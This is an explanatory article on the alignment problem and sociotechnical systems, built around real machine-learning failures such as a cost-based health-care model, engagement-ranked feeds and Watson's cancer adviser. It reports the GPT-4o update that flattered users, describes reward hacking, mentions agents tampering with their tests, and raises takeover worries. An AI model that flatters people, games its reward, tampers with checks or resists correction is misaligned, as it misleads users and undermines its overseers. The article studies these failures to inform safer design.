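# How real machine learning failures motivate the alignment problem, and why they must be studied as failures of sociotechnical systems

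## What are the alignment problem and a sociotechnical system?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Organisations use such programs to rank job applicants, flag benefit claims for fraud checks, set priorities for medical care and carry out tasks on computers. Some of these uses have harmed people. The fault in such cases may lie in the program, in the records it learned from, in how staff used its output, or in the rules and budgets they worked under.

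Researchers who work on the alignment problem ask how to make AI systems do what people intend and value. Researchers in the older field of sociotechnical systems study people, organisations, rules and technology as a single system whose parts produce outcomes together. An invented example can introduce the basic terms that both groups use.

### An example: ranking job applications

Suppose a logistics company receives 3,000 applications for 40 warehouse jobs, far more than its recruiters can read, so it buys a filter that ranks them. To build the filter, the vendor's engineers collect 20,000 applications from earlier years as training data. Each has a label, the answer the program must learn to predict, which is 1 if the company hired the person and 0 if it did not. A training procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers inside the program until the score it computes from the text of an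 application is close to the label. The trained program is the model. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) explains that machine learning works by detecting and exploiting statistical correlations in data to improve some measure of performance.

That measure is the objective, the quantity that the engineers design training to raise or lower. Here it could be the average squared gap between score and label. If the model gives 0.9 to an applicant whom the company turned down, the gap is 0.9 and its square is 0.81. A score of 0.2 for the same applicant would give a square of only 0.04. Training lowers the average of these squares over all 20,000 applications.

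The calculation includes nothing about how well people work in the warehouse. The company wants people who will do the job well, but it has no record of how the people it rejected would have done. The old hiring decision is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Deployment means putting the model to use. The vendor is the developer and the logistics company is the deployer. The company's recruiters read the top 200 applications, and all other applicants receive a rejection by email.

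Suppose the company's earlier recruiters tended to pass over people with a gap in their employment. The model reproduces this habit, so applicants who spent two years caring for a parent end up near the bottom of the list. The model does well by its objective because it predicts the old decisions accurately. Andrus and colleagues point out that such accuracy does not generally ensure good outcomes once people use the predictions to make decisions. An investigator could blame the label, the engineers who chose it, the cut-off at 200, or a recruitment budget that left nobody time to read further. The affected people include the rejected carers, although they never used the filter.

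### The alignment problem

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early statement of the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The checkers-playing machines of the day could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. Wiener concluded from them that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and so become both effective and dangerous. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine is trained on a war game. If the game's rules for victory do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that people who use such machines had better be sure that "the purpose put into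 the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

His warning applies when machines act so fast, or so irrevocably, that people cannot intervene before the action is complete. The factory owner is harmed both by a bad objective and by learning of the problem too late. Wiener compared people in this position to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he receives no signal about where his limbs are. He traced the danger to incomplete communication between two very different agencies, the human and the mechanical, so the fault belongs to the pair as much as to the machine.

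Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the worry a form on which engineers could run experiments. They defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of AI systems. In an accident, a designer has some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built and deployed for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They listed five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

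- *Side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster and its objective covers nothing but the cleaning.
- *Reward hacking*: the robot earns its reward when it detects no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight*: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to answer a question about every object.
- *Safe exploration*: the robot tries out ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
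- *Distributional shift*: the robot carries habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues sorted the problems by cause. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective and would persist even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Scalable oversight becomes a problem when designers know the right objective, or can consult someone who does, but checking it often is impractical. Safe exploration and distributional shift problems come from faulty learning, even though the objective is right. The hiring filter has a wrong objective, so training it on another million applications judged by the same recruiters would only make it reproduce their habits more exactly.

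The 2016 list has limits that matter for later cases. Amodei and colleagues treated fairness, privacy, security and economic effects as separate subjects. They also defined accidents as harm the designer did not want, so a company that knowingly used a filter to keep out carers would not have had an accident. They expected systems that only make recommendations to users to have relatively limited potential for harm, which assumes that users can and will correct bad recommendations. The scope has since widened. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) restates the 2016 problems and cites a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that counts monitoring and systemic effects as part of safety.

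The word "alignment" has spread too, and its meaning has loosened. Alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word should be able to say what should agree with what. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) finds three answers in the research literature. Under "task reliability", an AI system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want. Under "social judiciousness", it is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society. "Takeover avoidance" concerns the fear that future systems, far more capable than a hiring filter, will pursue goals hostile to people and resist control. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among researchers with this last concern.

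These aims can conflict. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, succeeds on task reliability but fails on social judiciousness if its users become addicted. Work that stops a language model from inventing facts makes it more dependable, but researchers who fear a takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent and therefore better able to deceive its overseers. Jha and colleagues grant that some work can serve more than one aim. Filtering the training data, for example, may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance, with little loss of the abilities that task reliability needs. They make a conceptual case and did not count how many researchers use each sense, though they cite a 2025 citation analysis which found that researchers in AI ethics and in AI safety mostly cite work from their own side.

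Defined broadly, alignment is agreement between what an AI system does or pursues and a stated target, which may be anything from one user's instructions to a society's values. A system is misaligned when it misses the target despite being competent enough to meet it. A system that cannot do its task at all has a functional failure instead. Using task reliability as the target makes this distinction unclear, because every shortfall in competence then counts as misalignment.

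### Sociotechnical systems

The idea of a sociotechnical system comes from British coal mining. In 1949 coal was the country's main source of power, but the newly nationalised industry was doing badly. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that productivity had not risen in step with mechanisation and that many men were leaving for factory work. Absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent, and labour disputes were frequent even though conditions of employment had improved.

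*Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951) examined how mechanisation had affected coal miners. Eric Trist was a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, and Ken Bamforth, a fellow there, had been a miner. Under the older "hand-got" methods, small teams dug coal from short faces, and each team was responsible for the whole cycle of work. The longwall method introduced machines and a single very long face. According to the summary of the article in Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, it also broke up the social structure of the workers who were supposed to benefit.

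The damage came from the way managers divided the work. A longwall needed many men, and managers gave each man a single task. In the conventional arrangement McLennan describes in *British Coal Industries*, every shift had fixed duties, face workers had specialised roles, the company paid separately for different tasks, and management rather than the men co-ordinated the cycle. Nobody at the face was responsible any longer for finishing what an earlier shift had left undone. Supervisors had to co-ordinate the tasks from outside, and according to Trist their supervision became coercive.

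Trist, Higgin and colleagues, who later studied pits in north-west Durham, added a technical cause. Mechanisation had reached the preparation of the face before it reached the work of getting the coal out and moving the face forward. They argued that this unevenness harmed the social and psychological side of the work, which in turn hurt the economic side, so the mine did not get the results it expected from its machines.

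Bamforth also found an exception when he went back to the South Yorkshire colliery where he had once worked. In a new seam, the Haighmoor, better control of the roof had made shorter faces possible. The area general manager had devised the technical scheme, and the men, with their union's support, had proposed how to staff it. They worked in largely self-governing groups, swapped roles and shifts, and needed little supervision. Trist reported low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity there, in sharp contrast to the conventional parts of the same pit. The comparison is only suggestive, because the new seam also had different physical conditions, and because the account is Trist's own recollection and he built his career on the idea.

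Trist concluded that economic performance and job satisfaction both depend on the "goodness of fit" between the people and the equipment. Engineers had been organising work however the technology seemed to require, and everyone involved had accepted this as a rule. The Haighmoor miners had mechanised but still organised themselves differently, so the machinery allowed more than one way to organise the work.

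Several AI researchers have since taken up the idea. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that alignment methods focus on data, model architecture and training algorithms and neglect the society in which the model will operate. In their toy example, two AI agents each try to get as much cake as possible, while their user wants it split equally. Without any rule, whichever agent cuts the cake takes all of it. If the user adds a rule that the cutter chooses second, the cutter gets the most cake by cutting equal halves. The user gets the desired result without changing either agent's objective. Real institutions rarely have rules this simple or this easy to enforce.

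### Model, machine learning system, institution

Trist studied sociotechnical systems at three levels: the working group with its equipment, the whole organisation, and the wider society. For machine learning, the smallest level needs dividing further, because a trained program and the software and procedures around it can fail separately.

| Level | What it includes | A possible fault in the hiring example |
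|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained program that turns inputs into predictions, text or actions | Low scores for people with a gap in their employment |
| Machine learning system | The model with its data, software and interface, and the decisions that people or programs make from its output | A cut-off at 200, with automatic rejection below it |
| Institution | The organisation that uses the system, with its staff, rules, budget and incentives, and the outside bodies that hold it to account | A manager who rewards recruiters for speed, and no route by which applicants can appeal |

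The sociotechnical system takes in all of this, along with the affected people.

A repair at one level may not fix a fault at another, so it matters where the fault lies. The vendor could retrain the model on records of job performance, but the applicant in 201st place would still be rejected without human review. Recruiters with more time, in turn, might rescue some good applicants whom a poor model had ranked low. The levels are not always easy to separate. Picking the label looks like a technical decision, but the vendor's engineers could pick only from the records that the company had chosen to keep.

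### Responsible machine learning

Responsible machine learning means deciding whether to build and use a machine learning system, and in what form, by weighing its benefits against its risks for everyone it affects. A risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Both benefits and risks have to be compared with what would happen without the system. Without the hiring filter, for example, tired recruiters with prejudices of their own might skim 3,000 applications. The practice has to cover the institution as well as the model because of what Andrus and colleagues call the "sociotechnical gap", the difference between the social outcome people intend for a system and what technical methods achieve. They write that research communities tend to define this gap by the danger they know best: extinction for AI safety, inequality for fair machine learning, and accidents for people who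 build robots and vehicles that work around humans. A responsible developer or deployer may also decide not to use a model, and Andrus and colleagues report that fairness researchers have become more willing to discuss such cases, including police use of facial recognition.

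## How can a system meet its objective and still do harm?

The hiring filter is an invented example, but a hospital, a social media platform and a chatbot developer have each used a real model with the same kind of fault. Each model did well on the quantity its engineers had chosen but badly on something that quantity left out.

### A health-care model that predicted cost

Many US health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial models to help choose who gets them. Models of this type score roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest of these models in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Unlike most outside investigators, they had access to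 the model's inputs, scores and objective, and to records of what happened to the patients afterwards.

The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The developer had left race out of the inputs. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme, and it asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

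The model predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The model passed one common test of fairness, that the same score should predict the same outcome in every group, though other tests can conflict with that one. But Obermeyer and colleagues found a disparity when they compared illness instead of cost. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

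The gap arises because equally sick people do not all receive the same care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on the likely causes. Transport, jobs and childcare keep poorer patients away from clinics even when they have insurance, and mistrust and discrimination affect how doctors and patients interact. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

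Accurate cost predictions do not help, as a simple example shows. Suppose the health system spends $1,000 per unit of medical need in one group and $700 in another. Two patients with 10 units of need each will cost $10,000 and $7,000, so even a perfect predictor of cost ranks the first above the second. If the hospital sets its cut-off at $8,400, a patient from the first group qualifies with 8.4 units of need, while a patient from the second must have 12. At any given predicted cost, patients in the second group have about 43 per cent more need.

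Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many places the disparity affected. They repeatedly replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used each patient's actual illness in that year, which a working model would have to predict, so 46.5 per cent indicates the size of the disparity, not the share a repaired model would select.

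The researchers also trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and tested each model on patients who were not in its training data.

| What the model learned to predict | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions found in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
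| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model trained on illness selected patients who accounted for somewhat less of the spending and somewhat more of the illness, and it nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had little warning that the choice of label mattered so much to Black patients.

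After finishing this analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the model's developer. The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the existing data and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. This was a trial on stored data, and at publication the teams still only hoped to include such changes in a future version of the product.

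There were reasons to choose cost as the original label. Care management programmes aim partly to save money, and insurance claims record cost for everybody, whereas no single number captures health. The Society of Actuaries had also judged ten widely used models by how accurately they predicted cost. The hospital left room for doctors to use their own judgement, but they corrected little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9 per cent.

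### Feeds ranked by engagement

Most social media platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. A model estimates how likely a user is to reply to, share, watch or linger over a post, and the platform puts the posts with the best predictions at the top of the feed. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten such reactions, including whether the user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. Engagement brings in advertising revenue and is also a proxy for what users want to see. The proxy fails if people engage with posts they would rather not see.

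In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants rated all the tweets in random order. Because both sets came from the same account on the same day, the comparison largely separates the effect of the ranking from users' choices of whom to follow.

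The researchers reported differences in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely the ratings spread. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD is a medium one. Tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD). Participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but they rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed (0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so it was working by the company's measure.

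Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by how much the participants said they wanted them. It contained less anger and hostility, but most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. What people say they want is a better proxy for their satisfaction than what they click on, but it leaves out any interest society has in people hearing their opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, much of this problem disappeared. They had only about twenty tweets per person to rearrange, so a platform with millions to choose from might get different results.

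The ratings record how people felt just after reading a tweet. A feed's lasting effects on people are harder to establish, and experiments have had mixed results. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users engaged less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

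Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest a reason to be careful with that null result. In the summer of 2023 they paid users of X (formerly Twitter) to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who were used to it had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. An experiment that only removes an algorithm can therefore miss changes the algorithm has already made. Readers will disagree about whether this shift in opinion is a harm. Neither switch had a significant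 effect on wellbeing or on affective polarisation (hostility between supporters of opposing parties).

Two other experiments changed the ranking instead of switching it off, and both found effects on hostility. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hatred or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, they moved such posts down the feed for some participants and up for others. The 1,256 participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Showing fewer of these posts raised the ratings by 2.11 points, and showing more lowered them by 2.48. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that come close to zero. The reranking had no significant effect on time spent, shares or likes. In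 a further analysis, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, which complicates the common claim that platforms profit from hatred as such.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test, which assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another inserted news from credible sources with varied politics. Averaged over all five, the alternatives lowered affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Users reported slightly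 worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), and the feed with added news was among those that lowered these ratings most. The study found no significant effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy or support for partisan violence.

These effects are small. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers. They expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because the people who write posts would adapt to the new ranking, but no experiment of this kind can test this. The evidence that engagement ranking selects angrier and more hostile posts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has made whole societies more hostile.

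### A chatbot update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. It also encouraged their anger and doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and in May it published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

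OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning. The model answers many prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and engineers decide how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These data are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

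OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The update did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided that the favourable results outweighed the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial had much the same weakness as the reward signal, since both measured whether people liked the answers rather than whether the answers were good for them.

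OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let some users try new versions early, and to be willing to block a release over behaviour problems even when it could not measure them cleanly. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored conversations for sycophancy and used the scores in training. It reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent. Both the diagnosis and the improvement are OpenAI's own claims, and it did not publish the reward weights that would let outsiders check them. The sycophancy score is also a new proxy and can leave things out too.

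### Goodhart's law and the cost of omission

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises for the measure. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites two results that support this for AI training. Skalse and colleagues proved that raising a proxy reward can lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold. Gao and colleagues found in experiments that stronger optimisation of a proxy first improved performance on a trusted measure and then worsened it.

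The law describes the GPT-4o case well, because user approval was a fair guide to quality until training pushed the model towards whatever won more approval. It describes the health-care case less well. Cost already understated the needs of Black patients before anybody trained a model on it, so optimisation did not make it a worse proxy. The model carried the existing error into decisions about who gets care.

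In each case, the objective leaves out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when such an omission must end badly. In its mathematical model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a "robot", which stands for any AI system, changes the world on the person's behalf. The person's value U rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise without end. The robot receives a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and raises it step by step as far as the limits allow.

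Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The designers put only the first two into the objective because the others are hard to measure. In the simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happened with every other pair of attributes the researchers tried as the objective.

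As a smaller example, suppose there are 10 units of effort to divide between a measured good *m* and an unmeasured good *u*, and the total value to people is √*m* + √*u*. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. The system's objective is to raise *m*.

| *m* | *u* | Value, √*m* + √*u* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
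| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Moving from *m* = 2 to *m* = 5 helps people, because the measured good is scarce and a little more of it is worth more than the *u* it replaces. An extra unit of *m* adds value at the rate 1/(2√*m*), and a lost unit of *u* removes it at 1/(2√*u*). The two rates are equal at *m* = 5. Beyond that point, each further unit of *m* does net harm, and at *m* = 8 people are no better off than they were at *m* = 2. Someone who watched only *m* would see steady progress from 2 to 10, and a trial that stopped at *m* = 4 would find a real benefit.

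Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if the robot settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If any were left, the robot could trade a little of it for more of a measured attribute, so it would not have finished. The second, their main theorem, is that complete optimisation of any fixed, incomplete proxy will leave the person at or below any chosen level of value, however low, under two conditions. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every level of value, the set of feasible states that reach it must be compact. Loosely, the second condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If that condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that the robot can optimise completely without the guaranteed loss.

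To see why the theorem holds, suppose the robot has reached the highest proxy score possible while keeping value at or above some level. If an omitted attribute can still fall, the robot can score higher by giving up some of it. A robot that optimises completely will therefore push value below that level. The 10-unit example shows the decline but not an unlimited loss, because *u* stops at zero and value cannot drop below 3.16. The loss would be unlimited only if *u* could keep getting worse and value kept falling with it.

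The theorem's relevance to real systems depends on its assumptions. It assumes one person with fixed preferences and a robot that nobody stops or corrects. It also applies once resources have run short, so that more of one good means less of another. Stray and colleagues' result for X suggests that platforms do not always face that trade-off. X users spent more time on feeds that also made them slightly less hostile, so the existing ranking was apparently not the best available even for engagement. When a system has room for this kind of improvement, its owner may be able to adopt a better objective without giving anything up.

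### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that designers routinely cannot write down everything that matters in an AI system's objective. They compare the objective with a contract between an employer and a worker, which has gaps because nobody can foresee every case and some terms would be too costly to write or enforce. Similarly, engineers cannot turn everything they care about into a reward that a system can learn from. Legal systems cope partly by letting a court fill the gaps later, when it knows more than the parties did. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI researchers should expect a lasting difference between the objective and what people want, and design for it.

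In one of the two safeguards Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine, the system holds every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, if 5 units go to *u*, 2 go to *m* and 3 lie unused, the system can raise *m* to 5 without harming anybody, and value rises from 3.65 to 4.47. If all 10 units are already in use, it cannot raise *m*. This safeguard is difficult in practice because the system would have to protect many things that nobody has written down.

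Alternatively, people can check the results at regular intervals and change the objective or switch the system off. If the robot may destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the robot reduces an omitted good only to free resources for a measured one. Small improvements in the proxy then raise value, as long as the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, *m* is the right objective at *m* = 2, and *u* would be the right one at *m* = 8. A person who checks often enough can stop at *m* = 5. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, which was Wiener's concern in 1960, and it must not interfere with their ability to change its objective.

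Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the process reaches the best possible state if the robot can both hold omitted attributes fixed and accept new objectives. At each check, the person names the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the robot trades one against the other. The proof assumes that people know how much each attribute matters to them, which is a demanding assumption in real cases. OpenAI's users could say whether they liked an answer, but the company could not tell from a single click whether the advice had served them well a month later.

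Whether a proxy is safe therefore depends on how far a system will optimise it and what people can observe in the meantime. Engineers can reasonably optimise a proxy when it covers what is most lacking, when the things of value it omits are protected or cannot fall far, and when somebody outside the training process measures those things and has the power to stop the system. The system must also be unable to tamper with these measurements, since some AI agents have tampered with their tests. The health-care case shows that a proxy must also relate to the goal in the same way for everyone affected, and an overall average can hide differences between groups.

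Safety also depends on what a prediction is used to decide. An insurer forecasting next year's budget needs to predict cost, and the health-care model did that with about equal accuracy for Black and White patients. The same predictions became harmful when a hospital used them to decide who was sick enough to need a nurse.

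## When is a failure misalignment, and when does the system simply not work?

The health-care model, the Twitter feed and the GPT-4o update all did well on the measures their developers had chosen. Many harmful systems do badly even on their developers' own measures. If a hospital buys a diagnostic model that cannot diagnose patients correctly, the main fault is that the product does not work, and people who debate the values behind it will overlook that fault.

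### Systems that never did their task

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and her co-authors made this argument in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They wrote that scholars, journalists and policymakers often ask whether an AI system is ethical or matches people's values without first asking whether it works or brings any benefit at all. They used case studies to identify four classes of failure, which the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reproduced. The hiring filter can illustrate each class.

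| Class | Types of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Impossible in principle or in practice | The vendor offers to judge honesty from a photograph |
| Engineering failures | Faulty design, faulty implementation, missing safety features | A programming error drops the second page of every application |
| Post-deployment failures | Poor robustness, attacks, unanticipated interactions | Applicants hide the wording of the job advert in white text to raise their scores |
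| Communication failures | Falsified, overstated or misrepresented capabilities | The vendor advertises an accuracy that it never measured |

Raji and her co-authors also argued that focusing on whether a system works makes neglected remedies available. For example, many countries already have laws on product safety and misleading advertising. An official who can show that a product does not work can use these laws without first settling whose values the product should follow.

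The four classes cover more than functional failure. For example, a wrong label is arguably a design failure, but a model trained on one may be highly competent. It is also harder to say whether a general-purpose chatbot works, because it has no single task. The interim report notes that researchers struggle to design representative tests for such systems, and that a system may behave differently in real use than in tests.

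Functional failures still occur in more capable AI systems. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examines "skills", packaged instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. The researchers confirmed 125 functional failures that skills had caused, and classed 86 as faults in how the task was implemented. In only two cases, a skill's misleading description led the agent to use it for a task it did not fit.

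### A cancer adviser that doctors did not use

In 2012 the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center began a project with IBM, the Oncology Expert Advisor, to use IBM's Watson software to help doctors choose treatments and match patients with clinical trials. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) put the cost at $62.1 million. Almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without approval from the university's board, according to CIO's *Texas hospital struggles to make IBM Watson cure cancer*. The project ended in September 2016 without the hospital ever putting the system into use.

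Accounts differ on what Watson learned from. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, write that privacy laws made patient records unavailable, so Watson's recommendations came from official guidelines and journal articles. But ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017) reports that the system was meant to analyse existing records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients. Both accounts could be right if the developers planned to use records but then could not get them.

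The reasons doctors did not use it are also disputed. Raji and Dobbe say that the advice was often too general to help in practice, and that no doctor trusted the tool enough to try it on real patients. They add that Watson could not keep up with new evidence. Their example is a cancer drug that US regulators approved on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors rewrote their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. This is a weakness in a system that learns from accumulated data, but it cannot explain what happened at MD Anderson, because Raji and Dobbe date the drug's discovery to 2018, two years after the project ended.

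Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* reports that nobody had updated the Advisor to work with the hospital's latest patient record system, so doctors could not use it with current patient data. Dworetzky (2017), in *MD Anderson puts IBM Watson project on hold*, reports instead that the break came from the business arrangement and had nothing to do with IBM's technology. The university's audit does not show which explanation is right, because it covered contracts and procurement but not how the system was developed. There is good evidence that doctors never had a tool they could use with their current patients, but much weaker evidence about how good its advice would have been.

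### Hundreds of COVID-19 models

In early 2020, researchers hurried to build models that could diagnose COVID-19 or predict which patients would become seriously ill. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a running review of these models. The reviewers rated each model for risk of bias, meaning flaws in a study's design or analysis that make its reported accuracy unreliable and usually too high. By April 2020 they had assessed 66 models, rated all of them at high or unclear risk of bias, and recommended none for use.

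One of these models predicted severe disease in children from two blood measurements. Its developers had data on 105 children, only eight of whom became severely ill. The model got a perfect score, but they tested it on the same children they had used to build it. With so few severe cases, a rule can fit the data by luck, and a test on the same children cannot show whether it did.

By the third update the review covered 232 models. All were still at high or unclear risk of bias, though *Update to living systematic review on prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis* names two as promising. The final version, from 2022, dropped diagnostic models because ordinary COVID-19 tests had become widely available. Wynants and colleagues rated 606 prognostic models, a count that includes 225 tests of existing models on new data. They found a high risk of bias in 545, an unclear risk in 32 and a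 low risk in 29. The most common problems were samples that were too small (67 per cent) and poor or incomplete evaluation (56 per cent).

Even studies at low risk of bias show how far performance can drop on new patients. The reviewers measured performance with the C index, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. In these studies, newly developed models scored between 0.77 and 0.93, while tests on independent data gave scores between 0.56 and 0.78.

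A high risk of bias means that nobody has shown whether the model works. Five models predicted adequately in studies at low risk of bias. But about two in five of the new models came in a form that doctors could use at once, such as a web calculator, and most had no sound evidence behind them. The review assessed studies and did not follow patients, so it does not show how many people the models harmed.

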